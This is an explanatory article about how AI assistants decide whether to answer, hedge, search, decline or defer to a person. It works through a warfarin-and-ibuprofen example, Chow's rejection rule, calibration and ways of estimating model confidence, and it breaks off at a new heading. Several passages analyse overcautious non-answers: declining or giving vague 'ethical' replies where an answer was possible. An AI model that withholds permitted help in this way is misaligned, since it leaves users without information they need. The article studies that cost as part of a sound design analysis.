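# AI systems that defer or look things up instead of answering

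## What can an assistant do when it might be wrong?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text and then writes new text piece by piece. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that wrong answers are written in the same fluent and often confident prose as right ones. Users therefore have trouble spotting errors by reading alone.

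An assistant that might be wrong has five options. It can simply answer, answer and add that it may be wrong (hedge), or search documents, databases or the web first (look up). It can also give no answer because it does not know enough (decline), or pass the case to a particular person, who then decides it (defer). Since at least 1970, computer scientists have studied programs that may "reject" a case instead of judging it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have spent decades studying how pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians respond to alarms and automated advice.

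The person's final decision matters most, and testing the assistant alone does not measure it. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an experiment published in Nature Medicine in which participants read medical scenarios and consulted chatbots. They named the right condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, such as going to the emergency room or staying at home. Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, attributed part of the problem to the conversation itself: "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model." A test that gives the model a complete description of the case would miss this problem.

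### One question, five moves

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can judge a prescription against a patient's details, uses these drugs to show why no fixed rule works, because 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes warfarin or has impaired kidneys. The right answer for her is no, at least until a doctor or pharmacist has looked at her case.

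OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. It also describes ChatGPT reviewing a Seattle man's medication list and flagging kidney risks and possible drug interactions, though companies tend to choose examples that show their products succeeding.

A plain answer gives the patient complete advice in seconds. Its only drawback is that it may be wrong, and how often that happens varies a great deal with the model and the question. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* put four patient questions about each of 20 cancer drugs to two consumer chatbots and compared their statements with expert fact sheets. Mean accuracy was 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. Small models do far worse on the kind of fact our patient needs. *LABEL* (2026) tested five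 small models from memory on five-option questions. The two largest picked the right use for a drug about half the time. On contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take the drug, every model scored between 22% and 27%, where guessing gives 20%. One likely reason is that articles state a drug's uses up front and leave its warnings in long lists. The scores do not carry over to leading chatbots, which run on much larger models, but any model that learns from such articles is exposed to the same imbalance between uses and warnings.

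When an assistant hedges ("probably not, but I'm not certain"), the patient gets the same advice but has to work out how much the doubt matters. She may ignore the doubt, in which case the hedge makes no difference, or act on it and spend time checking. A hedge on every answer is of little use, because she can't use it to tell the shaky answers from the sound ones.

Looking something up gives the user a sourced answer, but it takes longer and uses more computing, and the model can still misread the right document. *FDARxBench* (2026) tested models on questions about drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Average accuracy on simple factual questions rose from 0.22 from memory to 0.53 with the full label supplied. On questions that required combining several facts, it rose only from 0.34 to 0.40. The length of the labels was part of the difficulty, since the models did better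 when given just the relevant passages.

No label lists this patient's kidney function or the other pills she takes. An assistant can ask her about those before it makes any of the five moves, and given Bean's remark it often should, but it also has to use her answers. Khosravi and colleagues found that removing the patient's details hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training for the task, which suggests that these models were making little use of the details.

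If the assistant declines, it avoids giving a wrong answer but leaves the user's question entirely unanswered. Declining seems to have no downside if only wrong answers are counted. But a patient who asked about taking ibuprofen for a sore back may then guess or ask a worse source.

An assistant that defers sends the question to someone else, such as a pharmacist, who then decides. The patient gets a judgement from an accountable person but has to wait for it, and the pharmacist has to spend working time on it. The wait can be long, since seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI. A chatbot that replies "ask your pharmacist" has declined to answer and given directions, which is easy to mistake for deferral. No pharmacist has received the case, so none will notice if the patient never calls.

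### Lack of knowledge, harm and caution

The research literature often uses one word, abstention, for every kind of non-answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusing to answer a query and gives three grounds: nobody could answer the question as it stands, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. In the survey's formal version, the designer scores each ground from 0 to 1. The system gives no answer if any score is 0, answers fully if all three are 1, and otherwise follows the designer's rule for combining the scores.

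That is a reasonable way to build a system, because the output looks much the same in each case, but it is a poor way to describe what happens to the user. If the assistant declines our patient's question because it lacks the information, a drug label or a pharmacist can provide it. If someone asks how to poison a relative with warfarin, the model may well contain the answer, and more evidence should not change the outcome. Here, "decline" refers only to not answering for lack of information. Refusing a harmful request raises different questions.

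Some non-answers fit neither description. *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* compared four models on drug treatment and interactions, and found that one, Gemini Advanced 2.0, often avoided specific answers on ethical grounds, such as the risk of a patient following a treatment without consulting a physician. A patient who receives such a cautious reply cannot tell whether the model lacked the information or withheld it, and each case calls for a different reaction.

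A published abstention rate can include heavily hedged replies as well as replies that decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on questions they cannot answer, uses a second model to classify the replies. Under that model's instructions, abstention includes "I don't know", "I am not sure", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a flaw in the question.

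### Confidence, calibration and coverage

To choose among the moves, a system needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right, called its confidence. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about medicines, 60 of them with 95% confidence and 40 with 70%. It is well calibrated if its accuracy matches those figures, with 57 of the 60 answers right and 28 of the 40. If only 20 of the 40 were right, it would be overconfident on that group.

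An assistant can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. The assistant above gets 85 of its 100 answers right. Another assistant that also got 85 right could attach a confidence of 85% to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Useful estimates have to be higher for the right answers than for the wrong ones, as well as correct on average.

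If the first assistant answers only when its confidence is above some threshold, say 90%, it answers 60 of the 100 questions (a coverage of 60%), and its errors fall from 15 to 3. But the other 40 questions go unanswered or go to somebody else, and the assistant would have answered 28 of those correctly. Any system that holds back answers makes this tradeoff, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how many questions it left unanswered. Where to set the threshold depends on how serious the errors are.

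In selective prediction, a system shows its output only on cases where its confidence is high. In a related method, learning to defer, designers train the system to choose whether it or a human should decide each case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually favourable example, in which a model sorted photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal. The researchers set the system to defer about 1% of the images to humans. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred, which is close to chance. The researchers estimate that this approach needs at most about 3 hours of human work a month, compared with 302 hours for reviewing every image.

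Few assistants will make so large a share of their errors in so few cases. The 57.7% figure shows only that the model did poorly on the deferred images. People might not do better on them, since a blurred shape on the horizon is hard for anyone to identify.

### Following and not following

The patient still has to act, whatever the assistant advises. The usual way to judge her behaviour is to consider both whether the assistant was right and whether she followed its advice.

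| | She follows the advice | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** ("don't combine them") | Good: she leaves the ibuprofen alone | Underreliance: she takes it anyway |
| **System wrong** ("they're fine together") | Overreliance: she takes both | Good: she checks, or leaves the ibuprofen alone |

Ibrahim and colleagues trace the two failures to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation. Both terms describe what people do, regardless of how much they trust the system. For example, a patient who distrusts chatbots can still follow a chatbot's advice because it is late and her back hurts.

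The table doesn't show whether the advice changed her decision. If she had already meant to avoid ibuprofen, correct advice would put her in a good cell without having helped her. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten used a scheme like this one. About ten others used measures that address this problem by recording a person's decision before and after the advice. They measure how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right reject bad advice. These measures are better evidence of judgement, but they require people to commit to an answer first, which chatbot users rarely do.

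The table also scores outcomes, which penalizes people who act sensibly. Suppose the patient follows every answer marked 95% and checks every answer marked 70%. With the calibrated assistant described earlier, 3 of the 60 answers she follows will be wrong, and each will count as overreliance. Nobody can avoid that without already knowing the answers. We can fairly expect her to follow the system more often when it is more likely to be right. When the assistant declines or defers, it gives no advice to follow, so only her final decision can be scored.

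### Warnings and silence

Unlike an adviser, an alarm is quiet most of the time. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) therefore distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking its silence to mean that all is well. (This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "overreliance".) *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) explains that false alarms reduce compliance, while missed dangers reduce reliance. Designers usually set alarms to go off easily because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. This trades some compliance for more reliance.

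Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while an alert system monitored a display of nearby aircraft. The system was right 75% of the time. One version made ten misses and ten false alarms per 80 aircraft, and another made four misses and sixteen false alarms. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alerts less but kept the cursor on target better. This fits the idea that they could ignore the traffic display while the system was silent.

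A chatbot that hedges some of its answers works like an alarm of this kind, because the hedges change how users read all its other answers. Suppose it warned our patient last week that it was unsure about a cough syrup, and tonight it approves the ibuprofen without a caveat. She has some reason to take the missing caveat as a sign of certainty. People routinely draw inferences from what others leave out of a conversation, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. Nothing suggests they stop when they talk to a machine that writes like a person.

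In tests by Khosravi and colleagues, the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without special training, flagged 88% of the unsafe prescriptions and 33% of the safe ones. A patient who skipped every flagged medicine and took the rest would go without about a third of the safe medicines and take about one in eight of the unsafe ones.

Users may only partly learn how far to trust such warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light, which gave some of them no useful information. They partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Repeated irrelevant warnings can also make people less responsive, an effect known as alert fatigue.

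### Why so much of the evidence comes from cockpits and clinics

People in aviation and medicine worked with automated warnings long before chatbots existed, and mistakes in those fields can kill, so researchers had both the opportunity and a reason to study these warnings. But their subjects were in a very different position from our patient. The student pilots had flight training and practised before the experiment. They knew that the alert would make both kinds of error, and they met 80 aircraft in each condition, which gave them some chance to learn how the alert behaved. They could also look at the traffic display to see whether the alert was right.

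The patient asks her question only once. If she takes both drugs and nothing happens, she learns nothing about the chatbot's reliability, and she has nothing to check its answer against unless she reads the leaflet in the box. Findings from trained operators may therefore overstate how well the public can tell good advice from bad. But unlike a pilot with another aircraft closing in, she can usually wait to take the ibuprofen until she can ask a pharmacist.

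## How should it choose among answering, hedging, looking up and declining?

When an assistant that might be wrong answers a patient's question, the patient gains if the answer is right and loses if it is wrong. In 1970 C. K. Chow, who studied machine pattern recognition, worked out when a machine should take that risk and when it should reject the case. His rule is a good place to start, although it leaves out searching, hedging and what the patient does next.

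### Chow's rule

Give a right answer a score of +1, a wrong answer −c, and declining 0. The number c expresses the stakes. At c = 4, one wrong answer undoes the good of four right ones. If the assistant's confidence p is calibrated, answering is worth on average

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Declining is worth 0, so the assistant should answer only if this is above 0, which means only if

p > c/(1 + c)

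The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 50% when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), 80% when c = 4, and 99% when c = 99. If wrong answers do no harm, the threshold is 0 and the assistant should always guess. A test that counts only right answers creates this incentive. No policy that relies on the same confidence can do better on average, because the rule takes the better option in every case.

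The rule appears in the literature in several forms. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses an older convention, in which the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount for rejecting a case. If that amount is 0.2, the machine should answer when its confidence is above 0.8, the same threshold as with c = 4. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, starts from the threshold t and derives the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), which is again 4 when t is 0.8.

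The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) rightly calls impossible to know in practice. An assistant with a threshold of 0.8 loses nothing by mistaking a probability of 0.88 for 0.96, since it answers either way. Small mistakes near the threshold also do little harm. Answering when the true probability is 78% loses only 0.1 points on average. Gross overconfidence does much more harm. An assistant that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time loses an average of one point per answer.

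*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that a threshold ignores how a model spreads the rest of its probability. In its example, two models both give the correct option 40%, but one puts nearly all the remainder on wrong options, while the other puts 39% on "I don't know". The difference doesn't affect the choice between answering and declining, since both models are far below 0.8. It might affect what to do next, because a model that splits its probability among three specific answers has something specific to look up.

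### Paying for a search

Suppose our patient asks a question about her medicines, the assistant is 70% confident of its answer, and c = 4. Answering directly has an expected score of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, so by Chow's rule the assistant should decline and score 0. It could also search before choosing whether to answer.

It makes sense for the assistant to search when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for searching. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. It is the expected value of the best move after the search, minus the value of the best move now. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and the search finds a decisive source 60% of the time. The assistant can then be 97% confident in whatever answer the source supports, even if it contradicts its first guess, and an answer at 97% is worth 0.97 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.85. The other 40% of the time it finds nothing, stays at 70% confidence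 and declines, which is worth 0. Searching is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.46, and it would beat declining at any penalty below 0.51.

Searching can also help when the assistant is already confident enough to answer. At 90% confidence, a plain answer is worth 0.5, and searching first raises that to 0.66. With these figures, searching is worthwhile up to a confidence of about 95%. The assistant should therefore answer at once above 95% and search below it. If the search finds nothing, it should answer if its confidence is above 80% and decline otherwise.

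All this assumes that the assistant reads the source correctly. If it were right only 80% of the time after finding a decisive source, answering would be worth exactly 0, and the search would lose 0.05 for no gain. This is a realistic concern because the models in *FDARxBench* often made mistakes even when given the full drug label.

### Hedging and the user's next step

A hedge is only as good as the user's response to it. Suppose a user who checks pays 0.1 in time and effort and ends up right 95% of the time. Her outcome is worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.65. A user who doesn't check acts on the answer, which is worth −0.5 as before. If a share q of users check, hedging is worth

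0.65q − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.15q − 0.5

This beats declining only if more than about 43% of users check. It beats searching only if more than about 83% do.

Even that comparison overstates the value of hedging, because the assistant can search first and hedge only when it finds nothing. This does better than hedging straight away, however many users check the answer. If every user checks, the combination is worth 0.72, compared with 0.65 for hedging alone. The advantage shrinks if users would check the same sources that the assistant has just searched without success, since they would then be right less than 95% of the time.

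The formula also uses the same checking rate for right and wrong answers, but a hedge helps more if it appears mainly on wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 34% of an AI partner's wrong messages when the researchers attached hedges to only those messages, down from 59%. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, some appeared on right messages, and the researchers found no significant effect.

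### When declining leaves the user guessing

Scoring a non-answer at 0 assumes that the patient is no worse off than if she had never asked. That is fair if she waits and calls a pharmacist. If she guesses instead and is right half the time, declining is worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5, a full point less than the plain answer's −0.5.

| Move (confidence 0.7, c = 4) | User without an answer waits | User without an answer guesses |
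|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Decline | 0 | −1.5 |
| Hedge, 40% check | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Hedge, 60% check | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Search, then decline if nothing turns up | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Search, then answer plainly if nothing turns up | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Search, then hedge if nothing turns up, 60% check | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the user will guess when the assistant doesn't answer, the threshold for answering no longer depends on the stakes. She faces the same gains and losses whether she relies on her guess or the assistant's answer, so c cancels out, and the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. High stakes justify holding back only if the user has a safer option than guessing. A developer who raises the threshold for medical questions because errors are serious assumes that patients have such an option, which they may not have late at night.

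### Passing the case to a person

When the assistant defers, the alternative to its answer is somebody else's judgement. Suppose a pharmacist would be right with probability h, and the handover costs k in waiting and working time. Passing the case on is worth h(1 + c) − c − k, which beats a plain answer when

h − p > k/(1 + c)

So the pharmacist's advantage in accuracy has to outweigh the burden of the handover, and the higher the stakes, the smaller that advantage needs to be. With h = 0.95 and k = 0.3, passing the case on is worth 0.45, almost the same as searching. Searching first and passing on only the failures is worth 0.64, because the pharmacist then handles just 40% of the cases.

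The h in this formula is the pharmacist's accuracy on the case at hand, which can differ greatly from their average. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel built their method, learning to defer, around this point. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at spotting a form without pigment. Under Chow's rule the model should pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain judgement. The model should also defer on cases it handles fairly well if the doctor handles them better.

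To train such a system, the designer minimises the total loss of the model and the person together. For each case, let s be 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it decides the case itself. The quantity to minimise is the sum over all cases of

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss + k)

In Madras and colleagues' version, a decider's loss on a case is larger when it gave the true answer a lower probability. They prove that this version reduces to ordinary rejection when the person's loss is the same for every case. Chow's rule meets this condition because it assigns the same loss to every rejected case.

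The simplest way to use the objective is to choose the cutoffs after the model is trained. Madras and colleagues also trained the model and the decision to defer together, which lets the decision depend on features of the case as well as on the model's confidence. Either way, the designer needs records of what people decided on similar cases. The records can come from many pharmacists, but the system then learns when to defer to a typical one, who may not resemble the pharmacist on duty. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag later showed how to train such a system so that, with enough data, it approaches the best possible rule. When deferring carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, that rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

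These calculations all assume that people perform the same whatever the system's policy. Madras and colleagues say they treat the human decision-maker as a fixed black box. Their experiments couldn't test the assumption, because the decision-makers were simulated (one accurate, one biased, one inconsistent). A real pharmacist who receives only the hard cases, and more of them each hour, may do worse on each. The calculations also assume that the checking rate q stays fixed. Suppose 60% of users check when hedges are rare, but only 40% do once the assistant hedges twice as often. The value of each hedge then falls from 0.19 to −0.04, even for hedges that were useful before. Alert fatigue gives some reason to expect this, and experiments on deferral test the assumption more directly.

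### How OpenAI ranks the outcomes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this ranking.

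The order of the plain outcomes in OpenAI's list agrees with Chow's scores for any c above 0, so it does little to determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Two developers could both endorse the list and still set very different thresholds. One who thinks a wrong answer does a tenth as much harm as a right one does good should let the model answer at 10% confidence, while one who thinks it does 99 times as much harm should require 99%.

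Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* show how much depends on the missing number, c, which is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The later model scores higher if c is above about 0.04, so almost anyone should prefer it. But it scores better than a model that declines every question only if c is below about 0.85. At c = 4, it averages −0.82 per question, compared with −2.76 for o4-mini and 0 for a model that always declines.

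OpenAI's ranking places declining to answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, which is right if most users don't check what they're told. That may well be true of the actual public, but the assumption isn't visible in the ranking itself. In the medicines example, a hedged wrong answer is better than no answer if more than about 86% of users check, because the hedge then sends nearly all of them to a better source. If users who get no answer would guess, the threshold falls to about 54%.

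The surrounding text is more useful than the list. When a model lacks confidence, OpenAI wants it to use a tool to gather more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, especially when an error could do real harm. OpenAI also wants models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. This is close to the calculation above, where a hedge that changes nobody's behaviour adds nothing. But the word "should" makes the guidance broader, because it also covers a warning that a sensible user would act on, even if the actual users won't.

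Models also don't always follow a published policy. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the document on 87% of 596 test prompts, as judged by another OpenAI model. The prompts cover everything from tone to safety, so the figure doesn't show how often the models follow this particular ranking.

### Whose stakes?

Somebody has to choose c, and the right value differs from user to user. Suppose ten people ask the same question about a dose. For nine of them an error would be a nuisance, with c = 1. The tenth has failing kidneys, so for that person c = 31. The average is 4, so an assistant that can't tell them apart should use the 80% threshold if the aim is the best total result. But a 50% threshold would be better for the nine, and the tenth needs one of about 97%.

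Using the average also assumes that small conveniences to nine people can offset a serious harm to a tenth. Many people would reject that assumption in medicine, and a designer who rejects it should set c closer to the tenth person's value. The other nine would then lose many answers that would have helped them.

The stakes can also depend on which answer the assistant gives. Wrongly telling our patient not to combine ibuprofen with warfarin prolongs her back pain, while wrongly telling her that the combination is fine may cause bleeding. Suppose a mistaken "no" has c = 1 and a mistaken "yes" has c = 19. The threshold for saying no is then 50%, so an assistant that is 70% confident in "no" should say it. It should say yes only above 95% confidence. Designers of medical assistants would probably gain more from separating these two errors than from refining a single threshold.

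Chow's rule can handle stakes that vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that differs from case to case, and the threshold changes with that cost. Finding out the cost is harder. The user usually knows the most about it, which is an argument for giving her the probability and letting her apply her own threshold. OpenAI's default discourages this. Its models should express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. "I think" could mean 60% or 85%, and a user with a threshold of 80% needs to know which.

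Alternatively, the user or developer could tell the model what the stakes are. Moon tested this on twelve versions of small open models, using questions with short factual answers. At a stated confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed how often the models declined. Moon then gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

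These models are far smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots, and some of those larger models do decline more often when the stated threshold rises. Still, a developer who writes "only answer if you are 90% sure" into a model's instructions should check that the number has any effect. Having ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold is safer, because raising the threshold then can't lead to more answers. That requires confidence estimates that stay accurate on new questions. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, a 75% threshold applied by software did worse than offering the models the "I abstain" reply.

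Some organisations avoid choosing c by limiting how many cases the system may reject. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* develops this approach for situations in which nobody knows the costs. A clinic whose pharmacist has time for 20 questions a day could send her the 20 that the system is least certain about. This is practical, but it still implies a choice of c. If the system is 85% confident in the most certain of those 20 answers, the clinic has in effect set its threshold at 85%, and on a busier day the threshold will be different without anyone deciding to change it.

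It is probably best for whoever deploys the assistant and is responsible for its mistakes to set a default that users can change. OpenAI's document does roughly this by letting developers and users override its guideline on expressing uncertainty. But companies have their own incentives. A wrong medical answer can bring a lawsuit, whereas a patient who gets no answer and guesses badly is unlikely to be recorded. That could push a company's c above its users', while the fear of losing customers to a rival that answers more readily pushes it down.

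### Asking the user

Asking the user a clarifying question is another way to get information, and it often takes little effort. It is the obvious choice when the user knows the missing fact offhand and no document contains it. Suppose someone asks only whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. If nine in ten people who ask this can take it safely, answering yes is worth 0.5 at c = 4. One question about her other medicines and her kidneys might make the assistant 98% sure either way, which is worth 0.9, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to her is less than 0.4 on the same scale.

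A question can also be worth asking if it reveals only the stakes and leaves the assistant no surer of the answer. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident in its answer to the ten people with the dose question. If it can't tell them apart, it should decline for all of them and score 0. If it asks about kidney disease first, it can answer the nine who don't have it, at an expected score of 0.4 each, and decline only for the tenth. This averages 0.36 per person, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

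Asking the user a question is worthless if every likely reply would lead to the same advice. Dong, Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *Value of Information* (2026). The model lists what the user might want or have, with a probability for each possibility. It drafts a few multiple-choice or yes/no questions, considers the possible replies to each, and estimates how much the answer would improve its final decision on average. If the gain from the best question outweighs the user's effort in answering, the model asks it. Otherwise it acts. They tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using two models from 2025. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal,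 the procedure scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49.

That result supports weighing stakes as well as confidence, since a model using a threshold tuned for animals asks too few questions about diseases. It doesn't show that the procedure would work as well in a real clinic, because the researchers set the value of a correct answer and the penalty for each question in advance, and a real assistant lacks those numbers. The procedure also relies on the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model will ask too few questions.

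OpenAI similarly tells its models to weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, and to try context and outside sources before asking the user. One of its examples is a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. The model should ask for the name of the medicine, and OpenAI counts both a guess of ibuprofen and a flat "I can't answer that" as violations. But if someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the one in New York, answer, and mention that there are other Rochesters. OpenAI counts asking which one the user meant as a violation.

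The difference is whether the user will notice a wrong guess. Someone who wanted colleges in Minnesota will notice at once and say so. A prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tells the model that it can commit to an answer early because the user will correct one that is off-topic. But if the assistant assumes our patient takes no other medicines and doesn't say so, its answer will still look on-topic to her, and she won't know to correct it.

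Stating the assumption ("if you don't take blood thinners, yes") would add a few words to the answer and let her catch the problem herself. Models rarely do this without prompting. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave models questions that lacked a detail needed to answer them. Of the 471 answers the models attempted, only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first, and 52% of the 471 were wrong.

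## How well can a language model tell what it does not know?

Chow's rule and its extensions all need a probability that the assistant's answer is right. A language model doesn't supply this directly, because it only assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Researchers have to estimate its confidence from those probabilities, from what it says about its own certainty, from whether it gives the same answer twice, or from the numbers it computes internally.

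### Word probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability and picking one. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This takes little extra computation, because the model already produces those probabilities, but the result depends on the wording as well as the content. Suppose that when our patient asks about ibuprofen, the model gives "No" a probability of 40%, "You shouldn't" 30% and "Avoid it" 20%. No single reply is above 40%, but all three give the same advice, which has a combined probability of 90%.

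A common way to measure a model's confidence in its own answer is to show it the answer and ask whether it is true or false. The researcher uses the scores the model gave to the words "True" and "False", not its reply. If the score for "True" is higher by z, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−z), so equal scores mean 50% and a difference of 2 means about 88%. This adds one short step per answer.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,000 trivia questions. They showed an answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, and combined the results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. The filter showed answers to 71% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, although even the lower threshold should allow at most 35%. They then calibrated the scores on 500 other questions, replacing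 z with αz + β and choosing α and β to fit how often the model had been right. After calibration, the filter showed answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. At the 85% threshold, it showed two answers out of 2,000.

Calibration reduced coverage so much because it corrected the confidence scores without changing their order. AUC, a standard measure of that order, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 50% and a perfect signal 100%. Qwen's AUC was 78% both before and after calibration.

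Many developers can't use these scores. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* that the methods need a model's internal figures, which companies often withhold from customers. The researchers also found that thresholds set on one kind of question worked poorly on others.

### Confidence in words

A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but an answer such as "I'm 90% sure" is also generated text and need not match the model's chance of being right. In experiments summarised by Terven and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues found that such statements were often overconfident and that asking for them in different ways helped unevenly. Lin and colleagues found that extra training can make them more accurate.

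Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the working sometimes contains doubts that the answer leaves out. Xie and colleagues built a detector that looks for these doubts. They removed a necessary fact from each of 400 maths problems and compared the models' working on the original and altered versions. From this they compiled a list of 102 telltale phrases, such as statements that something is impossible to determine. The detector counts these phrases as the model writes and stops the model when they become too frequent.

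To set the limit, a developer runs the model on ordinary, answerable questions and records the highest frequency of doubt in each run. With 99 runs, a limit at the 95th-lowest of these figures will wrongly stop at most 5% of answerable questions, if new questions resemble the ones used in these runs. The developer doesn't need examples of unanswerable questions, which helps because it is hard to predict which ones users will ask. The method can also work on proprietary models if the company lets customers read the model's reasoning.

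### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is making something up may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, uses this by asking the same question several times and grouping the replies by meaning. If p is the share of replies in each group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

When replies are grouped by meaning, ten that all tell our patient "no" in different words have an entropy of 0. If five say no, three say yes and two say "only with food", the entropy is about 1.5 bits. Grouping keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty, but the user pays for generating ten answers and comparing them.

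The method misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If the articles the model learned from repeat a myth about a drug, ten replies may well agree on the myth. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, so this limit is known, but a patient can't tell which kind of error she is getting.

### Classifiers that read internal activations

As a model processes a question, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Researchers can record these for questions they already know the model should or should not answer, and use them to train a small program to predict whether the model should answer a new question. Running the program takes little computation, and it can make its prediction before the model has written a word. Building it requires labelled examples and full access to the model. Xie and colleagues add that it is hard to tell what such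 a program bases its predictions on, and that it may fail on questions unlike its training examples.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared several methods for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They tested the methods on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. The unanswerable questions were of three kinds: questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing.

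| Method | AUC, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| Agreement among one model's answers (semantic entropy) | 53% |
| Agreement among different models | 67% |
| The model's own leaning towards answering or declining | 78% |
| Classifier reading activations (HaMI) | 84% |
| Classifier reading only the components behind that leaning | 86% |

Semantic entropy did barely better than chance, but the test doesn't suit it, because a model that sensibly declines an unanswerable question every time is as consistent as one that accepts a false premise every time. The two classifiers also had an advantage, since they were trained on labelled examples from the same three datasets. On two datasets it hadn't trained on, the last classifier in the table still beat the model's own leaning, but by an average of 7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 12.

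### Why models guess

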